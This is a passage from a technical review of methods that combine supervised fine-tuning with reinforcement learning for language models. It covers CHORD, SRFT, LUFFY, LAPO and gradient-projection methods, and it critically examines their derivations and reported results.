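Here $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy that produced the demonstrations, and $\mu\ge 0$ sets how much the model loses by differing from it. The first term has the policy gradient derived above. For the second, the divergence expands to

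$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}\big[\log\pi_\beta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Training cannot change $\pi_\beta$, so only $-\log\pi_\theta$ contributes to the gradient. Together the two terms give

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{J}_\mu = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

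This is the RL gradient plus $\mu$ times the SFT gradient, so the common objective is the usual weighted sum of the two losses, apart from a constant that does not affect training.

### The Unified Policy Gradient Estimator

Lv and colleagues next write both terms in a single form, the Unified Policy Gradient Estimator:

$$\text{grad} = \mathbf{1}_{\text{stable}}\;\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\;\hat{A}\;\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta.$$

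It has four parts:

- The stabilisation mask $\mathbf{1}_{\text{stable}}$ is 0 for tokens whose update the algorithm considers unsafe and 1 for the rest. Clipping is the usual example.
- The reference-policy denominator $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ sets how strongly each token counts. It is separate from the frozen reference model in GRPO's KL penalty.
- The advantage $\hat{A}$ sets whether to make a response more or less likely, and by how much.
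- The likelihood gradient $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ turns that into changes in the network's parameters, and is the same for every method.

The table gives the entries for SFT, GRPO and LUFFY, a method that places expert solutions among the model's own attempts.

| Method | Mask | Denominator | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | $\pi_\theta$ | 1 for every demonstration |
| GRPO | Clipping | $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | Reward compared with the other rollouts |
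| LUFFY, on expert solutions | None | 1 | Reward compared with rollouts and expert solutions together |

Substituting the SFT entries gives $\nabla\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta = \nabla\log\pi_\theta$, as expected. For GRPO, $\nabla\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ equals the importance ratio times $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. With a denominator of 1, the gradient is $\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which reverses SFT's emphasis. For an advantage of 1, an expert token at probability 0.01 gets a push of about 0.01, and one at 0.9 gets 0.09. The less likely token therefore gets about a ninth of the push of the more likely one, whereas under SFT it got about ten times as much. LUFFY multiplies its gradient by a further shaping factor, which changes this balance.

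The exact form of the estimator needs probabilities that developers seldom have. To write both terms as one average over responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, Lv and colleagues give every response the advantage

$$\hat{A} = r(x,y) + \mu\,\frac{\pi_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}.$$

For a rollout, this requires the probability that the expert would have written the same text. For a demonstration, weighting its reward correctly requires $\pi_\beta$ in the denominator. If a person wrote the demonstration, neither number is available. SFT avoids the difficulty because $\pi_\beta$ cancels:

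$$\frac{1}{\pi_\beta}\cdot\mu\frac{\pi_\beta}{\pi_\theta}\cdot\nabla\pi_\theta = \mu\nabla\log\pi_\theta.$$

The missing probability does not cancel when a demonstration also carries a reward, as in LUFFY, so such methods replace it with 1. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that this adds considerable bias and that no practical dataset meets the usual justification's assumption that the demonstrations evenly cover everything the model might write. The estimator is useful as a catalogue of design choices, but none of the three methods in the table computes the combined advantage.

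### Why a shared formula can hide a conflict

Lv and colleagues conclude from the common objective that SFT and RL can train jointly "without intrinsic conflict". That does not follow, because any two losses can be added to make a single objective, even a loss and its negative. Their method, HPT, uses the model's success rate to choose one of the two losses for each prompt, so its results don't directly test the claim.

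The two terms share an optimum when the expert is always correct and the network can reproduce it exactly, because copying the expert then earns the highest possible reward and brings the divergence to zero.

The SFT and reward terms no longer have the same optimum once the expert makes mistakes. Suppose the expert solves a quadratic correctly by completing the square 90% of the time and writes the same wrong solution the other 10%. The SFT term is highest when the model reproduces these proportions, and the reward term is highest when the model is always right. With $\mu=1$, the policy that maximises their sum is wrong about 5% of the time, and a larger $\mu$ moves it closer to 10%. Filtering out wrong demonstrations removes this particular conflict.

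Even with perfect demonstrations, the two gradients can conflict on the way to a shared optimum. For example, the earlier model answers quadratics correctly by the formula (60%) or by completing the square (10%) and otherwise gets them wrong, while the expert always completes the square. We can simplify the arithmetic by treating each of the three outcomes as a single response with its own score. RL pushes each score by the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward of 0.7. SFT pushes the demonstrated response's score up by 1 minus its probability, and each other response's score down by that response's probability.

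| Response | Probability | Push from RL | Push from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, correct | 0.6 | +0.18 | −0.60 |
| Completing the square, correct | 0.1 | +0.03 | +0.90 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.30 |

Multiplying the pushes row by row and adding the products gives the dot product of the two gradients, $-0.108+0.027+0.063=-0.018$. Because it is negative, a small SFT step slightly lowers the average reward, even though the demonstration is correct. The step takes more probability from the formula than it adds to completing the square, and the rest goes to wrong answers. The early fall in accuracy under SFT in the CHORD experiments may have a similar cause.

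If $\mu$ is below about 0.014 in this example, an SFT step alone lowers the common objective. Lv and colleagues expect every estimator in their framework to improve that objective, given enough data and their assumptions about where the data comes from. More data would not help here, because the example has no sampling noise.

### What the conflict measurements show

Researchers usually say that two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, so the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report a "conflict ratio" between the SFT and GRPO gradients during joint training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The ratio averaged 0.505 over the first 100 steps, and its average in each ten-step window stayed between 0.499 and 0.513. They interpret this as persistent conflict.

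Neither their discussion of the ratio nor the table that reports it defines it. The natural candidate is the share of individual parameters that the two gradients push in opposite directions, since a value such as 0.499 suggests a count over many parts of the network. *ACE-SQL* (2026), a paper on translating questions into database queries, defines its own conflict ratio, for two other losses, as the share of gradient pairs with a negative cosine. With one pair per step, that definition would allow only multiples of 0.1 in a ten-step window.

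Under either definition, two unrelated gradients would score about 0.5, because a random direction is more than 90 degrees from a fixed one half the time, and two random numbers that are equally likely to be positive or negative have opposite signs half the time. Directly opposed gradients would score 1. A ratio of 0.505 is therefore what one would expect if the SFT and GRPO gradients were unrelated. Unrelated gradients do little harm because, in a space with 7 billion dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.00001 in size, so a small step along one barely affects the other's loss.

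The ratio doesn't prove that the gradients are harmless either. It may count a tiny disagreement as heavily as a large one, and a few parameters with large opposing gradients could make the dot product strongly negative. The size of the cosine would be more informative, especially when compared with the cosine between two batches of the same loss. That comparison would show how much of the disagreement is sampling noise.

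Yuan and colleagues also compared models after separate SFT and RL runs. They subtracted the base model's parameters from each trained model's and found that the two changes had opposite signs in 44.91% of parameters. This is below the 50% expected by chance, though parameters that one method left unchanged would also lower the figure. Among the 10% of parameters that RL changed most, the share was 48.33%. It fell to 7.1% when the researchers kept only the largest 10% of SFT's changes and set the rest to zero. Most of that drop results from the zeroing itself, since a change of zero has no sign. If the two sets of large changes were unrelated, about 10% of them would overlap and about 5% would have opposite signs.

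The difference in size between the SFT and RL changes may matter more. Yuan and colleagues found that SFT had changed the parameters about 30 times as much as RL, measured by the overall length of the change, so adding the two changes together lets SFT dominate. Some of this gap may come from the training settings, because the SFT learning rate was 50 times the RL one for the models they trained themselves.

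Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CORD*, give a clearer definition and a similar number. They trained agents, models that complete tasks through a series of actions, and found a negative cosine in 48.2% of the gradient records from one shopping task. But their second loss used self-distillation instead of demonstrations. The model scores its own tokens again with extra hints in the prompt, and training moves its unhinted probabilities towards the hinted ones. Because the model wrote the text itself, the result is weak evidence about the mismatch between a model's text and an expert's. The 48.2% is also close to the 50% that unrelated gradients would produce.

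### Projecting one gradient away from the other

Where gradients do conflict, projection can remove the opposing part. The developer chooses a direction $a$ to protect, usually the RL update, and changes the other direction $b$ only if their dot product is negative:

$$\tilde{b} = b - \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|^2}\,a.$$

Suppose a model has only two parameters, RL would move them by $a=(2,0)$, and SFT would move them by $b=(-1,3)$. The dot product is $-2$, so they conflict. Simply adding them gives $(1,3)$, which makes half as much progress on the RL objective as $a$ alone. Projection removes the backward part of $b$:

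$$\tilde{b} = (-1,3) - \frac{-2}{4}(2,0) = (0,3).$$

The combined update is now $(2,3)$, which fully restores RL's progress. SFT's progress, measured by the update's dot product with $b$, falls slightly, from 8 to 7. If the SFT gradient had been $(1,3)$, its dot product with the RL gradient would have been positive and projection would have changed nothing.

The guarantee covers only very small steps on the current batch. Optimisers such as AdamW rescale each parameter's update and carry over momentum from earlier steps, which can change the update's direction. The method needs both gradients separately, so it uses extra memory. Projection removes little when the gradients are almost at right angles. At a cosine of −0.01, the component it removes is only 1% as long as $b$.

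Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CGL*, applied projection to SFT on demonstrations. They trained an agent to operate seven groups of phone apps in turn, without returning to the data for earlier groups. CGL protects the GRPO gradient because GRPO forgot less than SFT in their preliminary tests. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, adding projection raised the share of correct steps from 81.90% to 82.10% and reduced the average drop on earlier app groups from 0.33 points to 0.05. When the method also adjusted the SFT weight during training, projection raised step accuracy from 82.23% to 82.33%. Both accuracy gains are smaller than the 0.31-point range of GRPO alone across three orderings of the app groups. Reducing forgetting is closer to the method's purpose, but the drop with GRPO alone was only 0.62 points, which left little to improve.

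*GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a blunter rule for text classification. Its model writes a guess, some reasoning and a final answer. SFT trains the guess, and RL trains the rest. Whenever the two gradients conflict, GTA drops the SFT loss for that update. In the two-parameter example, GTA would move the parameters by $(2,0)$, discarding the harmless 3 units of the SFT gradient as well as the opposing part. If conflict were as common as in the CORD records, the rule would discard almost half of the supervised updates.

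Across three models and four datasets, GTA was 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points more accurate than SFT, and it beat GRPO by more. Zeng and colleagues did not test GTA without the conflict rule, so these results can't show whether the rule helped. Supervising the guess clearly helped, since accuracy on a film-review dataset fell from 61.58% to 57.42% when they trained the guess with RL instead.

CORD reports the largest gains. It adds projection to three existing ways of combining GRPO with self-distillation and tests Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on household tasks in ALFWorld and online shopping in WebShop. The table gives success rates in percent.

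| Recipe | ALFWorld, plain sum | ALFWorld, projection | WebShop, plain sum | WebShop, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-SD | 76.4 | 77.9 | 55.8 | 59.4 |
| GRPO+OPSD | 65.0 | 80.9 | 64.8 | 64.5 |
| SDAR | 73.8 | 77.7 | 60.7 | 64.6 |

The 15.9-point gain for GRPO+OPSD is over a weak baseline, since GRPO alone reached 71.3% on ALFWorld. Each result also comes from one training run, and the reported error margins cover only repeated evaluations of the finished model. The variation between runs appears to be large. Yu and colleagues list the same loss, weight and projection rule for WebShop in two sets of CORD checkpoints, yet one model succeeded on 61.85% of tasks and the other on 55.55%. The lower score is below the 56.75% that the matching model without projection achieved.

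Another comparison casts doubt on the idea that projection helps by removing conflict. If that were the reason, projection should work best when it removes only the components of the distillation gradient that oppose the RL gradient. At the smaller of two distillation-loss weights, however, removing all components parallel to the RL gradient, including helpful ones, gave 62.65% on WebShop, compared with 59.35% for removing only opposing ones. At the larger weight, the results were close, at 61.25% and 61.85% respectively. Projection may therefore help partly by shrinking the distillation gradient, or the differences may be noise.

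Projection also doesn't settle how much weight the supervised loss should have. Multiplying a gradient by a positive number never changes the sign of its dot product with another gradient, so no positive weight can remove a conflict. But the weight determines how far the demonstrations move the model, including in directions that don't affect the reward.

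## Adding the two losses with a changing weight

The simplest way to put SFT and RL in one stage is to add their losses and choose how much each one counts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta), \qquad 0\le\mu\le 1.$$

The supervised loss has $\mu/(1-\mu)$ times the weight of the RL loss, which is 9 times at $\mu=0.9$ and about a nineteenth at $\mu=0.05$. (In Lv and colleagues' objective, $\mu$ multiplies only the supervised term and can be any positive number.)

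Zhang and colleagues, who use this loss in CHORD, note that SFT-then-RL is a special case. If $\mu$ can change with the training step $k$, and the supervised stage ends at step $K$, the two-stage order is

$$\mu(k) = \begin{cases}1 & k\le K\\ 0 & k>K.\end{cases}$$

Alternating between SFT and RL updates is another special case, in which $\mu$ switches back and forth between 1 and 0.

The equivalence applies only to the loss. Developers who run two stages can give each its own learning rate, and they don't have to generate rollouts during SFT. With $\mu$ strictly between 0 and 1, every step needs rollouts. At $\mu=0.9$, generating them takes as much compute as in pure RL, but the RL loss has a weight of only 0.1.

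### Supervised terms that protect old abilities

Developers added likelihood terms to RL well before CHORD, mainly to limit forgetting. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that they trained with PPO against a learned model of human preferences. PPO made the model worse at some standard tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds the log-probability of text from the pretraining data, so that training maximises

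$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

Here $r$ is the learned reward, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model before RL, and $z$ is a passage of pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 27.8. The extra term reduced the regressions and worked better than raising $\beta$.

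Like CHORD, PPO-ptx minimizes a weighted sum of an RL loss and a likelihood loss. Its likelihood loss is computed on pretraining text, which the model already predicts fairly well, so this term mostly keeps the model from changing. CHORD's likelihood loss instead pushes the model to change when a demonstration shows how to solve a problem that the model can't.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* report (2025) describes a similar auxiliary loss on hand-selected, high-quality examples. It is meant to keep the model from forgetting that data during RL and from overfitting to the limited set of RL tasks. ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025) instead adds a likelihood loss on correct rollouts, with a weight of 0.1, so that the model learns more from its rare successes. The model wrote these rollouts itself, so this loss adds no expert text.

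More recent evidence supports using such terms to limit forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) adds a replay loss, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, to the loss on a new task, and reports that replaying text the model had generated itself eliminated forgetting. However, the new task used ordinary next-token training, and RL may need replay less because it tends to cause less forgetting than SFT.

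### How CHORD phases out the demonstrations

CHORD uses the supervised term to teach the RL task itself. The term's weight $\mu$ starts at 0.9, falls to 0.05 over the first 200 steps, and then stays there, so the demonstrations contribute throughout training.

Consider an expert token to which the model gives probability 0.01, and a token at probability 0.5 in one of the model's own correct rollouts. If 2 of the 8 rollouts in the group are correct, that rollout has an advantage of 1.73. Before each loss averages over its tokens, the upward pushes on the two tokens' scores are:

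| | Expert token | Rollout token |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu=0.9$ | $0.9\times0.99\approx0.89$ | $0.1\times1.73\times0.5\approx0.09$ |
| $\mu=0.05$ | $0.05\times0.99\approx0.05$ | $0.95\times1.73\times0.5\approx0.82$ |

The expert token's push goes from ten times that of the rollout token to about a seventeenth.

For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same demonstrations and RL problems as in their two-stage experiments. They chose only problems with integer answers, so that a rule could check the answers reliably. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a response that ran past the length limit without an answer. The model generated 8 new rollouts per prompt before every update, and they used GRPO without a KL penalty. For tool use, where the model must call the right function with the right arguments, they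 again used Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct and 500 demonstrations, with 5,000 RL prompts. They lowered $\mu$ over 30 steps instead of 200.

The baselines included RL alone and RL started from the best SFT checkpoint. A second version of CHORD keeps $\mu$ fixed at 0.1 and weights each expert token individually.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use | Tokens per answer, mathematics | Tokens per answer, tool use |
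|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 77.1 | 1,423 | 118 |
| SFT, best checkpoint, then RL | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 76.1 | 4,830 | 489 |
| CHORD, decaying weight | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 77.6 | 6,081 | 197 |
| CHORD, fixed weight and token weighting | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 | 2,444 | 120 |

With the decaying weight, CHORD beat RL alone by 4.9 to 9.4 points on the three competitions. It beat the best two-stage result by only 1.0 to 2.4 points, which is little evidence of an advantage on tests this small. On tool use, it beat RL alone by half a point.

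The decaying weight did worse on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects besides mathematics. It scored 43.3, 8 points below SFT followed by RL and 2.5 below RL alone. CHORD scored 64.0 on the mathematics questions, slightly above the 62.1 from SFT followed by RL, so the shortfall was concentrated in other subjects. It scored only 32.0 on psychology and 43.4 on biology, where the two-stage order scored 51.8 and 64.0. SFT alone scored similarly to CHORD on those two subjects, at 31.7 and 42.0, so the weakness was repaired by a separate RL stage but not by RL alongside a small supervised term. The continuing supervised term may be the reason, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test a schedule that reduces its weight to zero.

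CHORD's mathematics answers were almost exactly as long as DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which shows how closely the model copied the expert's style. In their examples, Zhang and colleagues found that the model had fully adopted the expert's verbose reasoning and lost its own conciseness. Accuracy also fell early in training and then recovered, as it did under SFT alone, so the gradual transition did not prevent the disruption.

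CHORD's advantage over SFT followed by RL shrank when the demonstrations came from an expert whose style was closer to that of the model being trained. With demonstrations from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, CHORD's decaying weight scored 78.1 on tool use and SFT followed by RL scored 77.7. With demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1, the scores were 77.6 and 76.1. Much of the benefit of the smoother transition may therefore come from training more gently on unfamiliar text.

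Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on medical questions that no automatic rule can grade. Another language model scored the answers, and training with the decaying weight scored 80.6, against 76.8 for RL alone. But its answers were twice as long as those from RL alone, at 1,395 tokens against 685, while the expert's were 550. If the grading model was biased towards longer answers, some of the gain may come from length rather than better medical content.

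### Why a fixed weight can do worse than no demonstrations

Without token weighting, every fixed weight that Zhang and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did worse than the decaying weight. Weights of 0.5 and 0.1 lowered performance and could make the model worse than one trained with RL alone. A weight of 0.02 avoided most of this drop but did not significantly improve on RL alone.

They attribute this to a conflict, throughout training, between the expert's way of reasoning and the model's own. With a fixed weight, the supervised loss keeps pushing the model towards the expert's method even after the model has learned to solve every problem in its own way and RL provides no further training signal. Lowering $\mu$ lets RL determine which method the model uses late in training.

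Zhang and colleagues found that with $\mu$ fixed at 0.1, a base model's reward rose steadily, while an instruction-tuned model's did not. A fixed weight may therefore be adequate for base models, which most combined methods start from, but a poor choice for the instruction-tuned models that developers often have.

### SRFT's entropy-based weights

SRFT replaces the schedule with weights that depend on the model's current entropy. For each problem, the model writes its own rollouts, and training also uses an expert solution. The loss, which training minimises, has four parts:

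$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\text{SRFT}} =\; & -w_{\text{SFT}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}^{\text{demo}} \\ & - w_{\text{RL}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y^+\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y^-\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The top line applies the SFT loss and then an RL loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}^{\text{demo}}$, to the demonstrations. This RL loss compares each demonstration's reward with the rewards of the model's own rollouts. The bottom line raises the probability of the correct rollouts, $y^+$, and lowers that of the incorrect ones, $y^-$.

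This split follows from the basic policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Fu and colleagues give those rewards in their main text but list 1 and 0 in the appendix. They presumably intended −1, because with raw rewards of 1 and 0 the incorrect rollouts would contribute nothing to the loss.

The two weights are

$$w_{\text{SFT}} = 0.5\,e^{-H(\pi_\theta)}, \qquad w_{\text{RL}} = 0.1\,e^{H(\pi_\theta)},$$

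where $H$ is the policy's entropy. Training treats both weights as constants when it computes the gradient, so the model can't lower its loss by manipulating its own entropy.

| Entropy | Weight on SFT | Weight on correct rollouts | Weight on incorrect rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 1 |

A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95% and 5% has an entropy of 0.2. At an entropy of 1.5, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four or five tokens. Raising the entropy from 0.2 to 1.5 cuts the SFT weight to about a quarter of its value and nearly quadruples the weight on correct rollouts.

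SRFT is designed to keep entropy in a moderate range. Learning from unfamiliar demonstrations tends to raise entropy, so SRFT gives them less weight when entropy is already high. Reinforcing the model's own correct answers tends to lower entropy, so their weight shrinks as entropy falls. At an entropy of 0.2, a wrong rollout has about eight times the weight of a correct one, which further reduces the chance that the policy settles on a few answers.

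Fu and colleagues used SRFT to train the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The trained model averaged 59.1 on five mathematics benchmarks according to their abstract and 59.5 according to their main results table. In the version at the International Conference on Learning Representations, they report that SRFT beat RL methods without demonstrations by 9.0% on those benchmarks and by 10.9% on three tests outside mathematics. They also report that entropy stayed more stable during training.

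SRFT's lead over those methods reflects both DeepSeek-R1's solutions and the way SRFT uses them. SFT followed by RL also uses the solutions, and it averaged 52.5 in the comparison of training orders, which would leave SRFT about seven points ahead. That smaller lead is also uncertain, because a 2026 replication casts doubt on the supervised baseline.

To test the weights, Fu and colleagues set each one to a constant 1, and the average score fell by a few points. This does not establish that adapting the weights to entropy helps, because the test also changed their size. At an entropy of 0.2, a constant 1 is more than double the usual SFT weight and eight times the usual weight on correct rollouts. Setting each weight to a constant close to its average during training would have separated the effect of adapting from the effect of size.

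### LAPO: averaging logits instead of losses

Gan and Zhu (2026), in *LAPO*, combine two models' predictions instead of two losses. They fine-tune one copy of the model on demonstrations and freeze it, then train a second copy with GRPO. At every token, they average the two models' logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities:

$$z_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,z_\theta + \alpha\,z_{\text{SFT}}.$$

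The training system samples rollouts from the mixture and uses the mixture's probabilities in the importance ratio. The behaviour policy is therefore known exactly, unlike in training on an expert's text. The demonstrations influence which rollouts are sampled, but the RL stage has no supervised loss or KL penalty.

Averaging logits amounts to multiplying probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(v) \propto \pi_\theta(v)^{1-\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(v)^{\alpha}.$$

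Averaging the two models' logits keeps a token fairly unlikely if either model gives it a very low probability. Suppose the trained model gives 0.6 to a token that breaks the answer format and 0.4 to one that keeps it, while the SFT model gives them 0.01 and 0.99. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives the format-breaking token 0.305, while averaging the logits gives it about 0.11.

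Gan and Zhu tested Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, Chinese school mathematics and MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They compared LAPO with GRPO that started from the SFT model and used a KL penalty. With $\alpha=0.5$, LAPO gained 7% to 15% on competition mathematics and 2% to 5% on the other two datasets. In a test on the 3-billion-parameter model, LAPO also worked with 4 rollouts per prompt instead of 8, perhaps because there were fewer groups in which every rollout failed.

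These scores are for the mixture, which needs both models to answer each question. On a separate set of 200 problems per dataset, the RL-trained model scored higher on its own than in the mixture in four of the nine settings, including all three on MMLU. But on competition mathematics, the smallest model scored 53.0% on its own and 67.5% in the mixture. Answers in the wrong format counted as wrong, and the model on its own used the right format only 63% of the time.

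Some of LAPO's gain may come from mixing models rather than from training. Before any RL, Gan and Zhu mixed the SFT version of the smallest model with the original instruction-tuned version. On Chinese school mathematics, the original scored 0% because it never followed the answer template, the SFT version scored 39.8%, and the mixture scored 55.6%. The fairest comparison would also average GRPO's finished model with the SFT model at test time.

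LAPO can also adjust $\alpha$ during training. After each step, the trained model and the mixture both attempt 100 validation problems. Let $s$ be the number of problems that only the mixture solves, minus the number that only the trained model solves. The new weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-25)/35}}.$$

A net gain of 25 problems gives $\alpha=0.5$, and a net gain of 60 gives 0.73. If mixing makes no difference, $\alpha$ is still 0.33. This rule adds about 10% to the compute used to generate text, and on competition mathematics its results were similar to those of a constant $\alpha$ of 0.5.

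### What each weight responds to

With a fixed weight, the supervised loss counts as much after the model has learned what it can from the demonstrations as it did at the start. A schedule can lower the weight before the model overfits, but it depends only on the number of steps, so a developer must guess when overfitting will begin, and the schedule won't adjust if the guess is wrong. CHORD used different decay lengths for mathematics, tool use and medicine. The exact timing probably matters less with a gradual decline than with an abrupt switch.

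Reward is a more direct measure of whether the model still needs help. Zhang and colleagues tried

$$\mu = \max(0,\;\tau - \text{mean reward})$$

on tool use. With a threshold $\tau$ of 0.5, demonstrations stop contributing once the average rollout earns 0.5, and the model scored 78.1, slightly above the 77.6 from the step schedule. With $\tau=0.7$ it scored 75.6, below RL alone. The rule therefore replaced the choice of a decay length with the choice of a threshold. It could also reinforce its own errors: if unfamiliar demonstrations lower the reward, $\mu$ rises, and the model then trains on them even harder.

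Entropy avoids that loop, but it measures how confident a model is, not how often it is right. A model that confidently gets every problem right therefore gets the same large SFT weight as one that confidently gets every problem wrong. Instruction-tuned models often have low entropy and a settled style, so SRFT may give the largest SFT weight to the models that demonstrations are most likely to disrupt.

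The only direct comparison is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on tool use with the instruction-tuned Llama model, where SRFT scored 73.6, RL alone 77.1 and CHORD's decaying weight 77.6. SRFT had demonstrations for all 5,000 prompts, ten times as many as CHORD. Zhang and colleagues attribute its lower score to its use of one weight for all the tokens in a response, whether useful or irrelevant. However, they developed CHORD themselves. SRFT's constants also came from work on a base model, so retuning them might close some of the gap.

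Changing the overall weight may matter less than these designs imply. CHORD got its best scores on four of the five tests with a constant $\mu$ of 0.1. That value performed poorly until Zhang and colleagues also reduced the weight of expert tokens to which the model gave a very high or very low probability.

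## Placing expert solutions among the model's own attempts

A schedule such as CHORD's gives every prompt the same supervised weight, even those the model already solves. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, a method in which the weight instead depends on how well the model does on each prompt. LUFFY adds an expert solution to the group of rollouts that GRPO compares, so the advantage formula sets how much that solution counts.

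### Scoring the expert with the rollouts

For each prompt, the model writes 7 rollouts, and LUFFY adds one solution by DeepSeek-R1 to make a group of 8. A response earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The expert solution always earns 1, because Yan and colleagues removed wrong ones from the dataset beforehand. LUFFY subtracts the mean reward of all 8 responses but does not divide by the standard deviation. If $k$ of the 7 rollouts are correct, the mean is $(k+1)/8$, and the advantages are

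$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{7-k}{8}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{k+1}{8}.$$

| Correct rollouts out of 7 | Mean reward | Expert and each correct rollout | Each wrong rollout | Expert's share of positive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.625 | +0.375 | −0.625 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 14% |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

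If all seven rollouts fail, the model learns nothing from the prompt under plain GRPO, whereas LUFFY pushes it towards the expert solution. If four are correct, the expert solution has the same advantage as each of them, so the model mostly reinforces its own methods. If all seven are correct, the expert solution has no influence. LUFFY therefore shifts from imitation to exploration on each prompt as the model gets better at it, without the decay schedule that would be needed to reduce a fixed supervised weight.

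A long expert solution has more influence than the table suggests, because the table gives shares of responses, while LUFFY's loss sums over tokens. If the expert's solution has 4,000 tokens and each of four correct rollouts has 1,000, half of the tokens with a positive advantage come from the expert.

The method depends on the joint mean. Tan and Li (2025), in *Improving DAPO from a Mixed-Policy Perspective*, propose scoring expert solutions and rollouts against separate means. If every expert solution is correct, each one equals its own group's mean, and all their advantages are zero. (Their second proposal pools the expert solutions with failed rollouts, which restores the contrast.)

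### Two departures from importance sampling

In theory, the importance ratio for each expert token needs DeepSeek-R1's probability for that token in the denominator. Yan and colleagues set this probability to 1, so the ratio becomes $\pi_\theta$, the learner's own probability. They can then use existing datasets without running the expert again, even if the two models tokenize text differently.

LUFFY treats the expert's probability for every token as 1, which makes the ratio of the learner's probability to the expert's too small wherever the expert was unsure. If the expert gave a token probability 0.5 and the learner gives it 0.1, the correct ratio is 0.2, but LUFFY uses 0.1. The error is largest where the expert could have continued in many ways.

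LUFFY also drops clipping for expert tokens, which has no effect on the unshaped objective. When the advantage is positive, clipping takes effect only if the ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, and here the ratio equals a probability, so it can't exceed 1. The lower limit matters only when the advantage is negative, which it never is for expert solutions in LUFFY. Yan and colleagues found that clipping acted more often on the model's own rollouts in LUFFY than in ordinary RL, and they removed it there too, which did affect the results.

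### What the convergence theorem covers

Yan and colleagues prove a convergence result for training with importance weights. It assumes that the objective $J$ is smooth, with constant $L$, that no single sample's gradient is longer than $\sigma$, and that every weight lies between positive limits $\underline{w}$ and $\overline{w}$. With a suitable step size, $K$ steps of training satisfy

$$\min_{0\le k<K}\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla J(\theta_k)\|^2\big] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\,(J^*-J_0)\,L\,\overline{w}}{K\,\underline{w}}},$$

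where $J_0$ is the starting value of the objective and $J^*$ its best possible value. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

LUFFY as implemented does not clearly meet the condition on the weights. With the expert's probability set to 1 and no clipping, the weight is $\pi_\theta$, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the smallest weight falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the proof needs 100 times as many steps to give the same guarantee. The proof also moves the weight outside the average, as if it were unrelated to the gradient it multiplies. But when some samples consistently get larger weights than others, the average update can point in a different direction from $\nabla J$.

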